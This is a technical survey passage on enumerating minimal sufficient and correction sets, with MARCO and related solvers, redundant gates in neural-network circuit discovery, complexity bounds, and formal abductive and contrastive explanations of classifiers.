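The order in which MARCO tests seeds can save two more tests. If {A2, A3, A4} and {A1, A3, A4} come up before {A1, A2, A3}, their failures show that A1 and A2 belong to every sufficient set, and the second shrinking only has to try removing A3. Liffiton and colleagues include this shortcut in their optimized version. MARCO could also record the failures during shrinking, since the three sets that fail in round 1 are the same ones it later tests again as seeds. With that record, six tests are enough.

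Suppose a circuit has n components, p minimal sufficient sets and q minimal correction sets. With the largest seeds, MARCO needs at most n + 1 tests to find each minimal sufficient set, one for the seed and one for each component that shrinking tries to remove. It needs one test to find each minimal correction set. The total is therefore at most p(n + 1) + q, which is 13 for the four-component circuit.

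Any method needs at least p + q tests to prove its list complete. It has to test every minimal sufficient set directly, because a pass can only be inferred from a smaller passing set inside it, and a minimal set contains none. It also has to test every maximal failing set, because a failure can only be inferred from a larger failing set that contains it. For the four-component circuit the minimum is five tests, which is what the two-phase method needed.

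Because of the term q, MARCO can find circuits quickly but take a long time to finish. In the example with ten separate circuits of five components, the first ten seeds all pass, because each seed leaves out only one component from every circuit already found and includes all the components of the other circuits. MARCO finds all ten circuits within 465 tests, then needs another 9,765,625 tests to prove that there are no more.

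### Published benchmarks

Liffiton and Malik compared MARCO, CAMUS and DAA on 300 unsatisfiable formulas from the 2011 SAT Competition, a contest for Boolean solvers. Each program had one hour and 1.8 gigabytes of memory per formula. CAMUS listed every MUS for 41 formulas, MARCO for 25 and DAA for 24. But MARCO found at least one MUS for 244 formulas, compared with 113 for CAMUS and 51 for DAA. DAA often ran out of memory before finding one.

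When CAMUS did reach its second phase, it was much faster than MARCO. It produced more than a million MUSes on over 50 formulas, while MARCO passed 100,000 on only one. CAMUS typically produced most of its output in the last tenth of its running time, whereas MARCO produced results at a fairly steady rate from the start. CAMUS may therefore be better for a user who can wait for the complete list, but MARCO is the better choice if the run might have to stop early. An interrupted run of MARCO still yields genuine minimal sets, though it can't rule out others.

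Liffiton and colleagues repeated the comparison with the optimized MARCO and a 3-gigabyte limit. MARCO found two or more MUSes on 235 of the 300 formulas. The next best program, the CAMUS variant with shortened correction sets, did so on 58. No program produced a complete list of MUSes for more than 30 formulas.

Later programs are mostly designed to reduce the computation needed for shrinking. *Recursive Online Enumeration of All Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets* (Bendík, Černá and Beneš, 2017) introduced ReMUS, which looks for smaller seeds. After shrinking a seed S to an MUS M, it picks a subset of S that contains M and is nine-tenths the size of S, then searches for more MUSes inside that subset. It repeats this step as long as it can.

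In tests with a one-hour limit, ReMUS found more MUSes than MARCO on 162 of 292 Boolean formulas, and MARCO found more on 76. The tests also included 433 SMT problems, whose constraints can also involve arithmetic and functions. ReMUS found more MUSes on 118 of these, and MARCO found more on 15.

No program is best on every kind of problem. In *Evaluation of Domain Agnostic Approaches for Enumeration of Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets*, Bendík and Černá (2018) compared MARCO, ReMUS, DAA and TOME, an earlier program of theirs. TOME builds a chain of sets, each inside the next, from a small unexplored set to a large one, then uses binary search to find the first unsatisfiable set in the chain, which becomes its seed. ReMUS most often did best on Boolean and SMT problems. On 100 sets of formulas in linear temporal logic, which describes how a system behaves over time, TOME found the most MUSes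 every time, and MARCO found about twice as many as ReMUS on average.

The share of problems with a complete list varies mainly with the type of problem:

| Comparison | Problems | Complete lists |
|---|---|---|
| Liffiton and Malik | 300 Boolean | CAMUS 41 (14%), MARCO 25 (8%), DAA 24 (8%) |
| Liffiton and colleagues | 300 Boolean | At most 30 (10%) for any program |
| Bendík and colleagues | 292 Boolean | 24 (8%) by both MARCO and ReMUS |
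| Bendík and colleagues | 433 SMT | 245 (57%) by both |
| Bendík and Černá | 291 Boolean | 23 (8%) by all four programs |
| Bendík and Černá | 433 SMT | 238 (55%) by all four |
| Bendík and Černá | 100 temporal logic | 0 |

The rows that count only joint successes may understate what the best single program achieved. The Boolean formulas also have up to 16 million constraints, though size is a poor guide to difficulty. In the 2018 comparison, the number of constraints in a Boolean formula had a correlation of only about −0.1 with the number of MUSes found. The temporal-logic problems had between 145 and 238 constraints each, fewer than the 476 components of Qwen3-1.7B, and none of them yielded a complete list.

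Researchers have also built programs specifically for Boolean formulas. *Core-Guided Minimal Correction Set and Core Enumeration*, by Narodytska, Bjørner and colleagues, describes FLINT, which found more MUSes than MARCO on 143 of 295 formulas and fewer on 97. *Replication-Guided Enumeration of Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets*, by Bendík and Černá (2020), introduces another, UNIMUS.

The most recent tools use answer set programming, the rule language from the work on strong inconsistency. *An ASP-Based Framework for MUSes* (Kabir and Meel, 2025) introduces MUS-ASP, which translates a formula into rules that select some of its constraints and require every assignment of the variables to violate at least one of them. An answer-set solver then lists the selections that contain no smaller valid selection. MUS-ASP found more MUSes than UNIMUS on 508 problems and fewer on 141. It found more than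 MARCO on 555 problems and fewer on 86.

Kabir and Meel also ran MUS-ASP on a collection of problems used to test programs that count MUSes. MUS-ASP completed the list on 925 of them, UNIMUS on 545, and the specialized counter CountMUST on 887. MUS-ASP does worse on large formulas. On 85 problems it found no MUS while MARCO found at least one, so Kabir and Meel suggest switching to another program at 5,000 constraints.

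### What carries over to a neural network

MARCO's map, seeds, shrinking, growing and blocking clauses do not depend on what the constraints mean. Bendík and colleagues assume only monotonicity. *A formal proof and simple explanation of the QuickXplain algorithm* treats finding a MUS as one case of a more general problem, finding a minimal set that satisfies any monotone yes-or-no condition. A researcher with a monotone behavior test can therefore run MARCO on a network by replacing the constraint solver with that test.

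*MUST* (Bendík and Černá, 2020) presents a tool designed for this kind of replacement. The tool contains MARCO, TOME and ReMUS, and only one module, which reads the problem and tests and shrinks sets, depends on the type of constraint. Bendík and Černá recommend ReMUS for problems with at least hundreds of constraints and hundreds of MUSes.

The second phase of CAMUS carries over even more easily, because it works on a list of sets and runs no tests. *A Simple and Effective ASP-Based Tool for Enumerating Minimal Hitting Sets* (Kabir and Meel, 2025) presents MinHit-ASP, which writes one rule for each set in the list. The four-component circuit needs three rules: "A1", "A2", and "A3 or A4". Their answer sets are the two circuits. With a limit of 1,000 seconds, MinHit-ASP found all minimal hitting sets for 1,948 of 3,014 problems (65 percent), and the next best tool did so for 1,846. These figures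 exclude the time needed to find the correction sets, which is likely to be the slow part for a network.

Many of the speedups in the benchmarks do not carry over, because they depend on information that a behavior test doesn't provide. The most important is the unsatisfiable core, a smaller contradictory subset that a Boolean or SMT solver can return with almost no extra computation when it finds that a set of constraints is contradictory. According to Bendík and Černá, this core is usually close in size to an MUS, so little shrinking remains. An ablation test returns only pass or fail, so shrinking a seed of all 476 components in Qwen3-1.7B would take 476 further tests, even if the test were monotone. A verifier might return something like a core if it records which components its proof used.

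Other shortcuts use the formula itself. CAMUS attaches an on-off switch to each constraint, so a single call to the solver can search among many correction sets, whereas a behavior test checks one set at a time. FLINT takes a solution that violates a few constraints, flips one variable, and can often recognize a new correction set without calling the solver. MUS-ASP uses information about which constraints contain opposite values of the same variable to divide a formula into parts such that no MUS spans two of them. In Kabir and Meel's tests, adding this step to two others raised the number of complete lists from 305 to 655.

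The temporal-logic results are therefore a better guide to neural networks than the Boolean ones. Tests on temporal-logic problems are slow, and researchers have found few shortcuts for shrinking a seed, so starting with a small one matters more. TOME did better on those problems, which suggests trying it first when each behavior test is slow, although none of these comparisons included a neural network.

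The completeness proof also assumes a monotone test. On the XOR network with its original test, MARCO with the largest seeds would list only {v1, ..., v5}, the same set that the hitting-set calculation returned, and report the list as complete.

Random variation in the test can cause the same problem under a monotone rule. Some behavior tests sample the prompts or the replacement values, so a set close to the threshold may pass once and fail the next time. If {A1, A2, A3} had failed by mistake in round 5 of the trace, MARCO would have tried adding A4, seen the whole circuit pass, and recorded {A4} as a correction set. The new clause would have required A4 in every remaining set, but the clauses from rounds 1 to 3 rule that out. The map would again have had no solution, and the list would have contained only one of the two circuits. Fixing the sampled prompts and replacement values before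 the run prevents repeated tests from contradicting each other, but the list is then complete only for that sample.

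## Redundant gates: how many minimal sets exist and what finding them costs

The number of minimal sufficient sets in a network depends on how its components combine. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* distinguishes three kinds of gate, each made up of one receiving component and the branches that feed it. An AND gate works only if all its branches are present, and an OR gate works if at least one is. In an ADDER gate, each branch contributes its own amount, so removing any branch lowers the total.

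The paper builds a toy version of each gate from two attention heads with constant outputs. In the AND and OR gates, both heads output 1. The AND gate computes ReLU(x − 1) and the OR gate computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where x is the sum of the outputs that remain and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. In the ADDER gate, the heads output 1 and 1.5, and the gate outputs their sum.

| Gate | Both heads present | One head present | Neither present |
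|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 |

Noising compares the first two columns, where the OR gate's output stays the same, and denoising compares the last two, where the AND gate's output stays the same. The ADDER gate's output changes in both comparisons, so either method finds all its branches.

Noising searches differ in how much of an OR gate they miss. ACDC, a greedy method, removes the first OR branch it tries, because the output doesn't change, and keeps the last one. EdgePruning, which trains a mask over the edges, also keeps one branch, because a limit on the circuit's size removes the rest. Which branch survives depends on the search order in ACDC and on the mask's starting values in EdgePruning. EAP finds no branches, because it estimates each edge's effect from a gradient with all the other edges in place, where the OR gate's output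 is flat. Under denoising, the same happens to AND branches with all three methods.

### Gates in GPT-2 small

To address this, the researchers run both searches and compare the results. They label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. To check the labels on GPT-2 small's name-prediction task, they removed one or two edges into the same receiving component. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one. Removing a single OR edge did little damage. These results agree with the labels partly because of the labeling itself, since removing an edge that noising misses does little damage.

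The combined search also gave more repeatable circuits. The researchers extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits differed. For name-prediction circuits of 1,000 edges, pairs from the combined search differed on fewer edges than pairs from noising alone. The average reduction was 89.6 edges with EdgePruning, 21.8 with ACDC and 4.7 with EAP. This fits the explanation above, since EdgePruning and ACDC pick one OR branch more or less arbitrarily, while EAP picks none, so its circuits have less room to vary.

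Removing a combined circuit from the model damaged the behavior more than removing a noising circuit of the same size. But the two kinds of circuit reproduced the behavior about equally well when run on their own, so a researcher who tests only for sufficiency would see little difference between them.

The gate proportions varied with the search method. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges. EAP and EdgePruning found far fewer OR edges, and EdgePruning also found few AND edges, so most of its edges were ADDER edges. According to the paper, EdgePruning scores edges one at a time, which disadvantages two-branch AND gates because each edge is credited with only half the gate's effect. We therefore can't use these proportions to measure how redundant GPT-2 small is. The labels also depend on comparing noising and denoising circuits of similar size. If one circuit is much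 larger, some ADDER edges are mislabeled.

The functions of the connected heads give better evidence that the OR gates are real. Almost every OR gate in the name-prediction circuit receives edges from heads that do the same job, which suggests that these heads are backups for each other. AND gates usually combine heads with different jobs.

The paper states that any circuit decomposes into these three gates, but its analysis assumes that no branch counteracts the others. The canceling nodes in the XOR network violate that assumption. The counts below apply to gates whose branches only help produce the behavior, so that the behavior test is monotone.

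### How the threshold changes the count

In one of the paper's examples, an AND gate on components A1 and A2 and an OR gate on A3 and A4 each contribute 1 to the output. If the test requires the full output of 2, the minimal sufficient sets are {A1, A2, A3} and {A1, A2, A4}. MARCO solved this circuit in the previous section. The paper proves that a smallest fully faithful circuit contains every AND edge, every ADDER edge and any one edge from each OR gate. If the gates share no branches, the number of such circuits is the product of the OR gates' branch counts.

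The paper also considers the smallest set of edges whose removal does the most damage. Such a set contains every OR edge, every ADDER edge and one edge from each AND gate, which here gives {A1, A3, A4} or {A2, A3, A4}. These are the minimal correction sets for a more lenient test that accepts an output of 1, and the minimal sufficient sets for that test are {A1, A2}, {A3} and {A4}. The test above has different minimal correction sets, {A1}, {A2} and {A3, A4}, because breaking either gate lowers the output below 2. The minimal correction sets and minimal sufficient sets therefore depend on the test's threshold as well as the network.

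ADDER gates are especially sensitive to the threshold. Suppose ten branches contribute equally to an output. If the test requires the full output, the only minimal sufficient set contains all ten branches. If the test requires only 80 percent, any eight branches pass, so there are 45 minimal sufficient sets. Removing any three branches then makes the test fail, which gives 120 minimal correction sets, even though no branch is a dormant backup for another. A long list of circuits can therefore come from a tolerant test or from separate mechanisms, and repeating the count at several thresholds helps distinguish the two.

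### Ten gates or ten routes

Suppose a behavior requires ten OR gates, each with three branches, and no two gates share a branch. A minimal sufficient set takes one branch from each gate, so there are 3^10, or 59,049, such sets, each with ten of the 30 components. Disabling any one gate stops the behavior, so there are only ten minimal correction sets, each containing one gate's three branches.

The counts are reversed if the same 30 components form ten separate routes of three, like the circuits in the previous section. There are then ten minimal sufficient sets, one for each route, and 59,049 minimal correction sets.

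In both cases the shorter list completely describes the network. Ten lists of three branches contain the same information as 59,049 circuits, in a more useful form. A researcher should therefore list correction sets when a behavior needs many steps that each have backups, and sufficient sets when it has a few independent routes. The choice of seeds in MARCO can favor either kind of set, since large seeds tend to pass and lead to sufficient sets, while small ones tend to fail and lead to correction sets.

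Sometimes neither list is short. Elbassioni (2026), in *Unconditional Lower Bounds for the Fredman–Khachiyan Algorithms for Monotone Boolean Duality Testing*, uses a family of formulas that alternate AND and OR. The first is an OR of two variables. Each later formula takes four separate copies of the one before, joins them into two pairs with AND, and joins the pairs with OR. Read as networks, these formulas have the following counts:

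| Components | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal correction sets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 32 | 128 | 64 |
| 128 | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| 512 | 2,147,483,648 | 1,073,741,824 |

The last network has only slightly more components than the 476 that Tsui and colleagues searched in Qwen3-1.7B, yet each list contains more than a billion sets. The formula describing the network still fits in a few lines.

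### The largest possible number

No minimal sufficient set can contain another, so by Sperner's theorem, n components have at most (n choose n/2) minimal sufficient sets, with n/2 rounded down if n is odd. The same limit applies to minimal correction sets.

An ADDER gate with n equal branches has the largest possible number of minimal sufficient sets if the test requires half the full output. With 30 branches it has 155,117,520, about 2,600 times as many as the ten OR gates. The maximum is 6 for four components and a 142-digit number for 476.

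### Finding the sets and proving the list complete

The ten OR gates show how different these two tasks can be. Suppose a researcher has a monotone test but does not know how the 30 components are connected. If MARCO starts with the empty set and grows it, one whole gate is left out. That gate is the first correction set, and finding it takes 31 tests. The next seed contains one branch of that gate and leads to another gate in 30 tests. If MARCO keeps using the smallest possible seeds, it finds all ten correction sets in 31 + 30 + ... + 22 = 265 tests.

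The eleventh seed contains one branch of each gate, and it passes. No sufficient set can be smaller, because every sufficient set needs a component from each of the ten correction sets, and no two of those sets share a component. After 266 tests, the researcher has found every correction set and one of the smallest sufficient sets.

Proving that there is no eleventh correction set takes much longer, because it requires testing every minimal sufficient set and every maximal failing set (see the previous section). If one of the 59,049 circuits is untested, it might fail, and the 20 components outside it would then form another minimal correction set.

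Both 30-component networks therefore need at least 59,059 tests, whichever list the researcher wants. At one second per test, this takes about 16 hours, and the 512-component network above would take about 102 years.

There are two ways to avoid most of these tests. The first is to settle for showing that the ten correction sets are the only ones with three or fewer components. This takes at most 4,525 tests, because thirty components have 4,525 subsets of one to three components. The second is to use information beyond the pass or fail result that the bound assumes each test returns. For example, a proof that a gate needs one of its three branches, and nothing else from that gate, covers many sets at once.

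### Costs that remain when tests are cheap

A problem is in NP if a short piece of evidence can confirm each "yes" answer, and in coNP if the same holds for each "no" answer. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and no known algorithm solves them in polynomial time, meaning a worst-case running time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size.

Checking whether a set of constraints is a MUS is DP-complete. DP contains problems that combine one NP question with one coNP question. For a MUS, the coNP question is whether the set is unsatisfiable, and the NP question is whether every removal of a single constraint makes it satisfiable. For a circuit of k components under a monotone test, the corresponding check takes k + 1 tests. This takes little compute if each test is a run of the network, but it can take a great deal if each test requires a verifier to prove a property of every input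 in a region.

Finding a smallest set is harder than finding a minimal one. Deciding whether a formula has a MUS of at most k constraints is complete for Σp2, the level of the polynomial hierarchy just above NP. The problem is easier when testing a set takes little compute, but it is still hard. Karp proved in 1972 that deciding whether a collection of sets has a hitting set of at most k elements is NP-complete (cited in Gainer-Dewar and Vera-Licona, 2016, *The minimal hitting set generation problem*). Any such collection can describe a network in which each set lists the branches of a required OR gate, and a smallest sufficient set for that network is a smallest hitting set.

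The difficulty comes from branches that belong to more than one gate. Suppose three required OR gates have the branches {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}. There are only three minimal sufficient sets, {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, although multiplying the branch counts gives eight. When gates overlap like this, even counting the minimal sets is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula.

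Listing all MUSes may also be difficult even when satisfiability is easy to test. Kullmann and Clewer (2026), in *Simple minimally unsatisfiable subsets of 2-CNFs*, study formulas whose clauses contain at most two variables. Testing whether such a formula is satisfiable takes time proportional to its length. They describe the complexity of listing all its MUSes as "wide open", but give an efficient method for MUSes that include a clause with a single variable.

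### Turning one list into the other

In its second phase, CAMUS computes the minimal sufficient sets from a complete list of minimal correction sets, a computation called dualization. Murakami and Uno (2011) show in *Efficient Algorithms for Dualizing Large-Scale Hypergraphs* that finding the minimal passing sets of a monotone function from its maximal failing sets is the same problem.

The output can be exponentially longer than the input, as with the ten gates, so researchers measure running time against N, the combined size of both lists. The best known general algorithm, which Fredman and Khachiyan published in 1996, takes at most about N^(log N / log log N) steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent. This bound is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows faster than any fixed power of N but much more slowly than an exponential. With base-2 logarithms and the constant factor set to 1, the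 exponent is about 4.6 when N is a million and 7.5 when N is a trillion.

Their algorithm checks whether two given lists are duals of each other and, if they are not, can return a missing set. Elbassioni explains that one can therefore compute a full list with one call per set and a final call to confirm that nothing is missing. MARCO uses its map to make the same check after each round.

*An ETH-based quasipolynomial lower bound for Dualization* (Kobayashi, Kurita and Wasa, October 12, 2026) proved that dualization is impossible in polynomial time if the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) holds. ETH states that 3SAT, the problem of satisfying formulas with at most three variables per clause, takes time exponential in the number of variables. Two weeks later, new algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted ETH, so the proof no longer rules out dualization in polynomial time.

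The argument still holds under a weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose returning to in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. They prove that it is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3SAT with n variables in time 2^(n^c) for any constant c below 1. The new algorithms are too slow to refute this claim. Kobayashi and colleagues translate a 3SAT formula into a dualization problem of size about 2^(n^(2/3)), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. A polynomial-time dualization algorithm would therefore solve 3SAT in time below 2^(n^0.7), so combining the two papers rules out such an algorithm if the Satisfiability Hypothesis holds.

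Without that assumption, Elbassioni proves a narrower result, that both algorithms in Fredman and Khachiyan's paper take more than polynomial time on some inputs. A different algorithm might still run in polynomial time. Elbassioni also notes that in practice both algorithms run much faster than their proven limits.

The refutation of ETH is unlikely to speed up circuit searches soon. As *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) points out, an asymptotic bound on running time does not show whether an algorithm is faster on any instance small enough to write down.

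### Circuit discovery in the worst case

The results so far concern constraints and monotone tests, whereas *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyzes circuit questions directly for multi-layer perceptrons. These are plain layered networks that also form part of every transformer. The paper's basic test removes all neurons outside a circuit and requires the circuit to give the same output as the full network. Questions are local if they concern one known input and global if they concern all possible inputs. The table gives some of the paper's results, with u and k as limits on the number of neurons.

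| Question | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons? | NP-complete | Σp2-complete |
| Find a minimal sufficient circuit of any size | Not settled | Not settled |
| Find a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | Polynomial time | Not settled |
| Count the minimal sufficient circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Do some u or fewer neurons change the output when removed? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
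| Do some u or fewer neurons hit every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does removing any k or fewer neurons from a given group leave the output unchanged? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |

Adolfi and colleagues' test is not monotone, which explains the second row. Greedy deletion can therefore get stuck, as it did on the XOR network, so they can guarantee only a quasi-minimal circuit. They argue that ACDC, which runs in polynomial time, is suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to solve the harder problems.

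The row about changing the output corresponds to the ordinary definition of a correction set from the XOR example, and the row about hitting every sufficient circuit corresponds to the stricter one. For a single input, Adolfi and colleagues place the ordinary question in NP but the stricter one only in Σp2, one level higher, and they do not prove that it is that hard.

Most of the hard questions about small sets stay hard in the worst case even when an approximate answer is enough. Adolfi and colleagues show, under standard assumptions, that no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest sufficient circuit, and none can always come within whatever percentage of its size the user chooses. They also rule out three kinds of algorithm that may occasionally fail or run too long. The same limits apply to finding the smallest set of neurons to remove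 or patch.

Another approach is to look for a feature that stays small in practice and confine the exponential growth in running time to it. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if its running time is some function of that feature multiplied by a fixed power of the network's size. Adolfi and colleagues show that finding a small sufficient circuit is W[1]-hard, which is strong evidence that the problem is not fixed-parameter tractable. This holds even if the network's depth, its numbers of inputs and outputs, its largest weight and the size of the circuit are all small, so a shallow network can be as hard to search as a deep one. These results assume that the class W[1] contains problems that are not fixed-parameter tractable, instead of assuming ETH, and *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) does the same.

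The question in the table's last row is manageable when the group of neurons is small, because a researcher can try every removal. A group of 12 neurons has 4,096 subsets, however large the rest of the network is. Adolfi and colleagues also find a polynomial-time method for locating neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another, because the method can check each neuron separately.

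The hardness results all describe the worst network of each size, so they do not show that a particular trained network is difficult to analyze or has many circuits. The proofs use networks built to encode problems already known to be hard, and training may never produce similar ones. Boolean satisfiability is also NP-complete, yet MARCO found at least one MUS for most of the competition formulas in the previous section. Adolfi and colleagues point out that the NP-complete questions in their table translate efficiently into satisfiability problems, so circuit researchers could use the same solvers.

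They accept that trained networks might have a structure, such as redundancy, that makes circuits easy to find, but they conclude that the evidence so far is against it, citing existing methods that return unfaithful circuits or disagree with one another. Unfaithful circuits do suggest that the searches are failing. Disagreement is weaker evidence, because two searches of a network with ten redundant OR gates could return completely different circuits that are both correct.

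## Classifier decisions explained by every minimal set of input features

When researchers first listed every minimal set for trained models, the sets contained input features rather than the model's internal components. For example, a loan classifier might receive an applicant's income, age and debts, and one can ask which of these values determined the decision.

An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values in the input guarantee its class, whatever values the other features take. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to get a different class while the other features stay fixed. Let κ be the classifier, v the input and c = κ(v) its class.

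- A set X settles the decision if every allowed input x with x_i = v_i for all i in X has κ(x) = c.
- A set Y can overturn the decision if some allowed input x with x_i = v_i for all i outside Y has κ(x) ≠ c.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, prove that minimal abductive and contrastive explanations are the MUSes and MCSes of a single set of constraints. The fixed background constraints describe the classifier and require a class other than c. Each removable constraint sets one feature to its value in v. Together the constraints are contradictory, because the classifier returns c on v. An abductive explanation is a minimal group of feature values that keeps the contradiction, so it is an MUS. A contrastive explanation is a minimal group whose removal allows an input of another class, so it is an MCS. The hitting-set duality between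 the two kinds of explanation follows, and MARCO can list both.

The duality requires that any class other than c counts as a change. If a user asks only why the classifier did not predict one particular alternative, the dual sets rule out that alternative but may not guarantee c.

### A decision list with two explanations

A decision list is a series of rules that the classifier tries in order. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, give an example with five features, each of which can be 0, 1 or 2:

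1. If x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, the class is negative.
2. Otherwise, if x3 ≠ 1, the class is positive.
3. Otherwise, the class is negative.

On the input (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), the first rule gives a negative class. Features 4 and 5 appear in no rule, so the eight subsets of the first three features cover every case.

| Features that stay at 1 | Can the class change? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Set x1 and x3 to 0 |
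| 1 | Yes | Set x2 and x3 to 0 |
| 2 | Yes | Set x1 and x3 to 0 |
| 3 | No | Rule 2 cannot apply |
| 1 and 2 | No | Rule 1 applies |
| 1 and 3 | No | Rule 2 cannot apply |
| 2 and 3 | No | Rule 2 cannot apply |
| 1, 2 and 3 | No | Rule 1 applies |

The abductive explanations are {1, 2} and {3}, the minimal sets that prevent a change. The largest sets that still allow a change are {1, 4, 5} and {2, 4, 5}. The features outside each of these sets form a contrastive explanation, {2, 3} and {1, 3} respectively.

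A set that hits both {1, 2} and {3} must contain feature 3 and either feature 1 or feature 2, so the minimal hitting sets are the contrastive explanations {1, 3} and {2, 3}. A set that hits both of these must contain either feature 3 or both features 1 and 2, so the minimal hitting sets are the abductive explanations {3} and {1, 2}.

The explanation {1, 2} repeats the rule that applied. {3} is easier to miss because the classifier never reached the rule that mentions feature 3. Changing one feature at a time doesn't reveal it either, because no single change affects the class, just as no single removal stopped the behavior of the four-component network. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) describes a toy neural network with three inputs whose minimal explanations for (1, 1, 1) are also {1, 2} and {3}.

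### Complete lists for tree ensembles and decision lists

Ignatiev and colleagues listed every explanation for 17,811 decisions by models trained with XGBoost, which adds up the scores of many small decision trees. The models had 50 trees per class, each of depth 3. The last four columns of the table are averages per decision.

| Dataset | Decisions | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations | Solver calls | Seconds |
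|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 5,579 | 9.4 | 11.9 | 88.4 | 1.4 |
| Lending (bad loans) | 4,414 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 15.8 | 0.1 |
| Recidivism (reoffending) | 3,696 | 16.4 | 21.1 | 157.4 | 1.0 |
| Compas (reoffending) | 778 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 27.3 | 0.1 |
| German (credit risk) | 1,000 | 59.2 | 66.8 | 748.2 | 16.9 |
| Spambase (spam) | 2,344 | 8.1 | 10.6 | 75.2 | 2.9 |

The experiment took about ten hours of computing, and the slowest decision took 193 seconds. But these are small problems. For the spam data, the researchers kept only ten words per email because the full set would have taken too long.

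Ignatiev and Marques-Silva ran a similar experiment on 360 decision lists, trained on 72 datasets. The largest list had 2,055 rules, and the largest formula had 3.9 million clauses. Their program listed every explanation for every row of data within the 30-minute limit per model, whereas the programs in the MARCO section completed few of the Boolean competition formulas. One likely reason is that only the feature values can be removed here, while the clauses that describe the classifier are fixed, so a larger model makes each test slower but does not add subsets to search.

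The lists of explanations were also short, with no model averaging more than 22.7 abductive or 20.8 contrastive explanations per decision. Most decisions made by the decision lists had only one abductive explanation. In that case, by the duality, each feature in it is a contrastive explanation by itself. This helps explain why contrastive explanations were usually more numerous and smaller than abductive ones in both experiments.

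A partial list can still be useful. Ignatiev and colleagues trained an XGBoost model to distinguish real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones, using the 784 pixels of each image as features. They listed contrastive explanations in order of size, starting with single pixels. Many of the single pixels were at the edge of the image, where the model was relying on faint gray marks that the generator sometimes leaves by mistake and that real digits rarely have. Each of these pixels belongs to every abductive explanation of the model's decision, which the researchers could establish without listing any abductive explanations.

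### Neural networks

For neural networks, each test requires a verifier to prove that no allowed change to the released features alters the class. This problem is NP-complete. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) reports that earlier methods could explain networks with only about 20 ReLU units when the released features could take any value.

They made the problem easier by considering only inputs within a chosen distance of the original. The duality still holds, and any complete verifier that can hold chosen features fixed can run the tests. But the explanations depend on the distance. One of their examples returns class 1 if x1 is between 0 and 2 and 4x1 is at least x2 + x3. Without a distance limit, the only abductive explanation for the input (1, 1, 1) contains all three features. If the changes can add up to at most 1, fixing x1 is enough,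 because 4x1 stays at 4 and x2 + x3 cannot exceed 3.

With this restriction, Huang and Marques-Silva explained decisions by 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 ReLU units and five inputs. They computed one abductive explanation at a time, using five verifier queries for each. Listing every explanation for a decision would have taken at most 32 queries, because five inputs have only 32 subsets, but they did not do this. If a query ran out of time, their method would keep the feature being tested, so the explanation would still guarantee the decision but might not be minimal.

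Image classifiers have far more features. In *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2024) tested five networks that recognize digits or traffic signs. Their method, which runs up to 30 queries in parallel, took an average of 18 to 933 seconds to find one contrastive explanation, depending on the network. A version that ran one query at a time reached the four-hour limit on every image for three of the networks.

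They also describe a version of MARCO for these networks, but their enumeration experiment covered only two of the networks and stopped at 100 contrastive explanations per image. For one network, a digit classifier, finding a single explanation took 588 seconds on average, so finding 100 at that rate would take about 16 hours.

The contrastive explanations were large, with averages between 66 and 572 pixels. This is the opposite of the earlier experiments, probably because each pixel could change only slightly, so many had to change together. A contrastive explanation is a minimal hitting set of the abductive explanations, so each of its pixels must be the only one that hits some abductive explanation. Otherwise, that pixel could be left out. A contrastive explanation with 572 pixels therefore implies at least 572 abductive explanations of the same decision. Queries on that network took about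 19 seconds each, so finding 572 abductive explanations by greedy deletion, at 784 queries each, would take about 100 days without parallel runs.

Later work faces the same difficulties. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes limits on distance as necessary for meaningful explanations of complex models. *FAME* (2026) identifies running queries in sequence as the main bottleneck, since greedy deletion must settle one feature before the next. Its method avoids this ordering and uses graphics processors and incomplete verifiers, which are faster but sometimes fail to prove a true property.

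An incomplete verifier is safe for finding a set of features that settles the decision, because its proofs are valid. Enumeration is harder because it also relies on failed proofs. If the verifier cannot prove that a set settles the decision, MARCO would treat the released features as able to change the class, even though they may not be. The contrastive explanations could then be wrong, and the list of abductive explanations could be incomplete.

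### Whether a feature is involved at all

Someone auditing a loan decision may only want to know whether a sensitive feature, such as the applicant's sex, played any part. In *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022) call a feature necessary if it belongs to every abductive explanation, relevant if it belongs to at least one, and irrelevant if it belongs to none.

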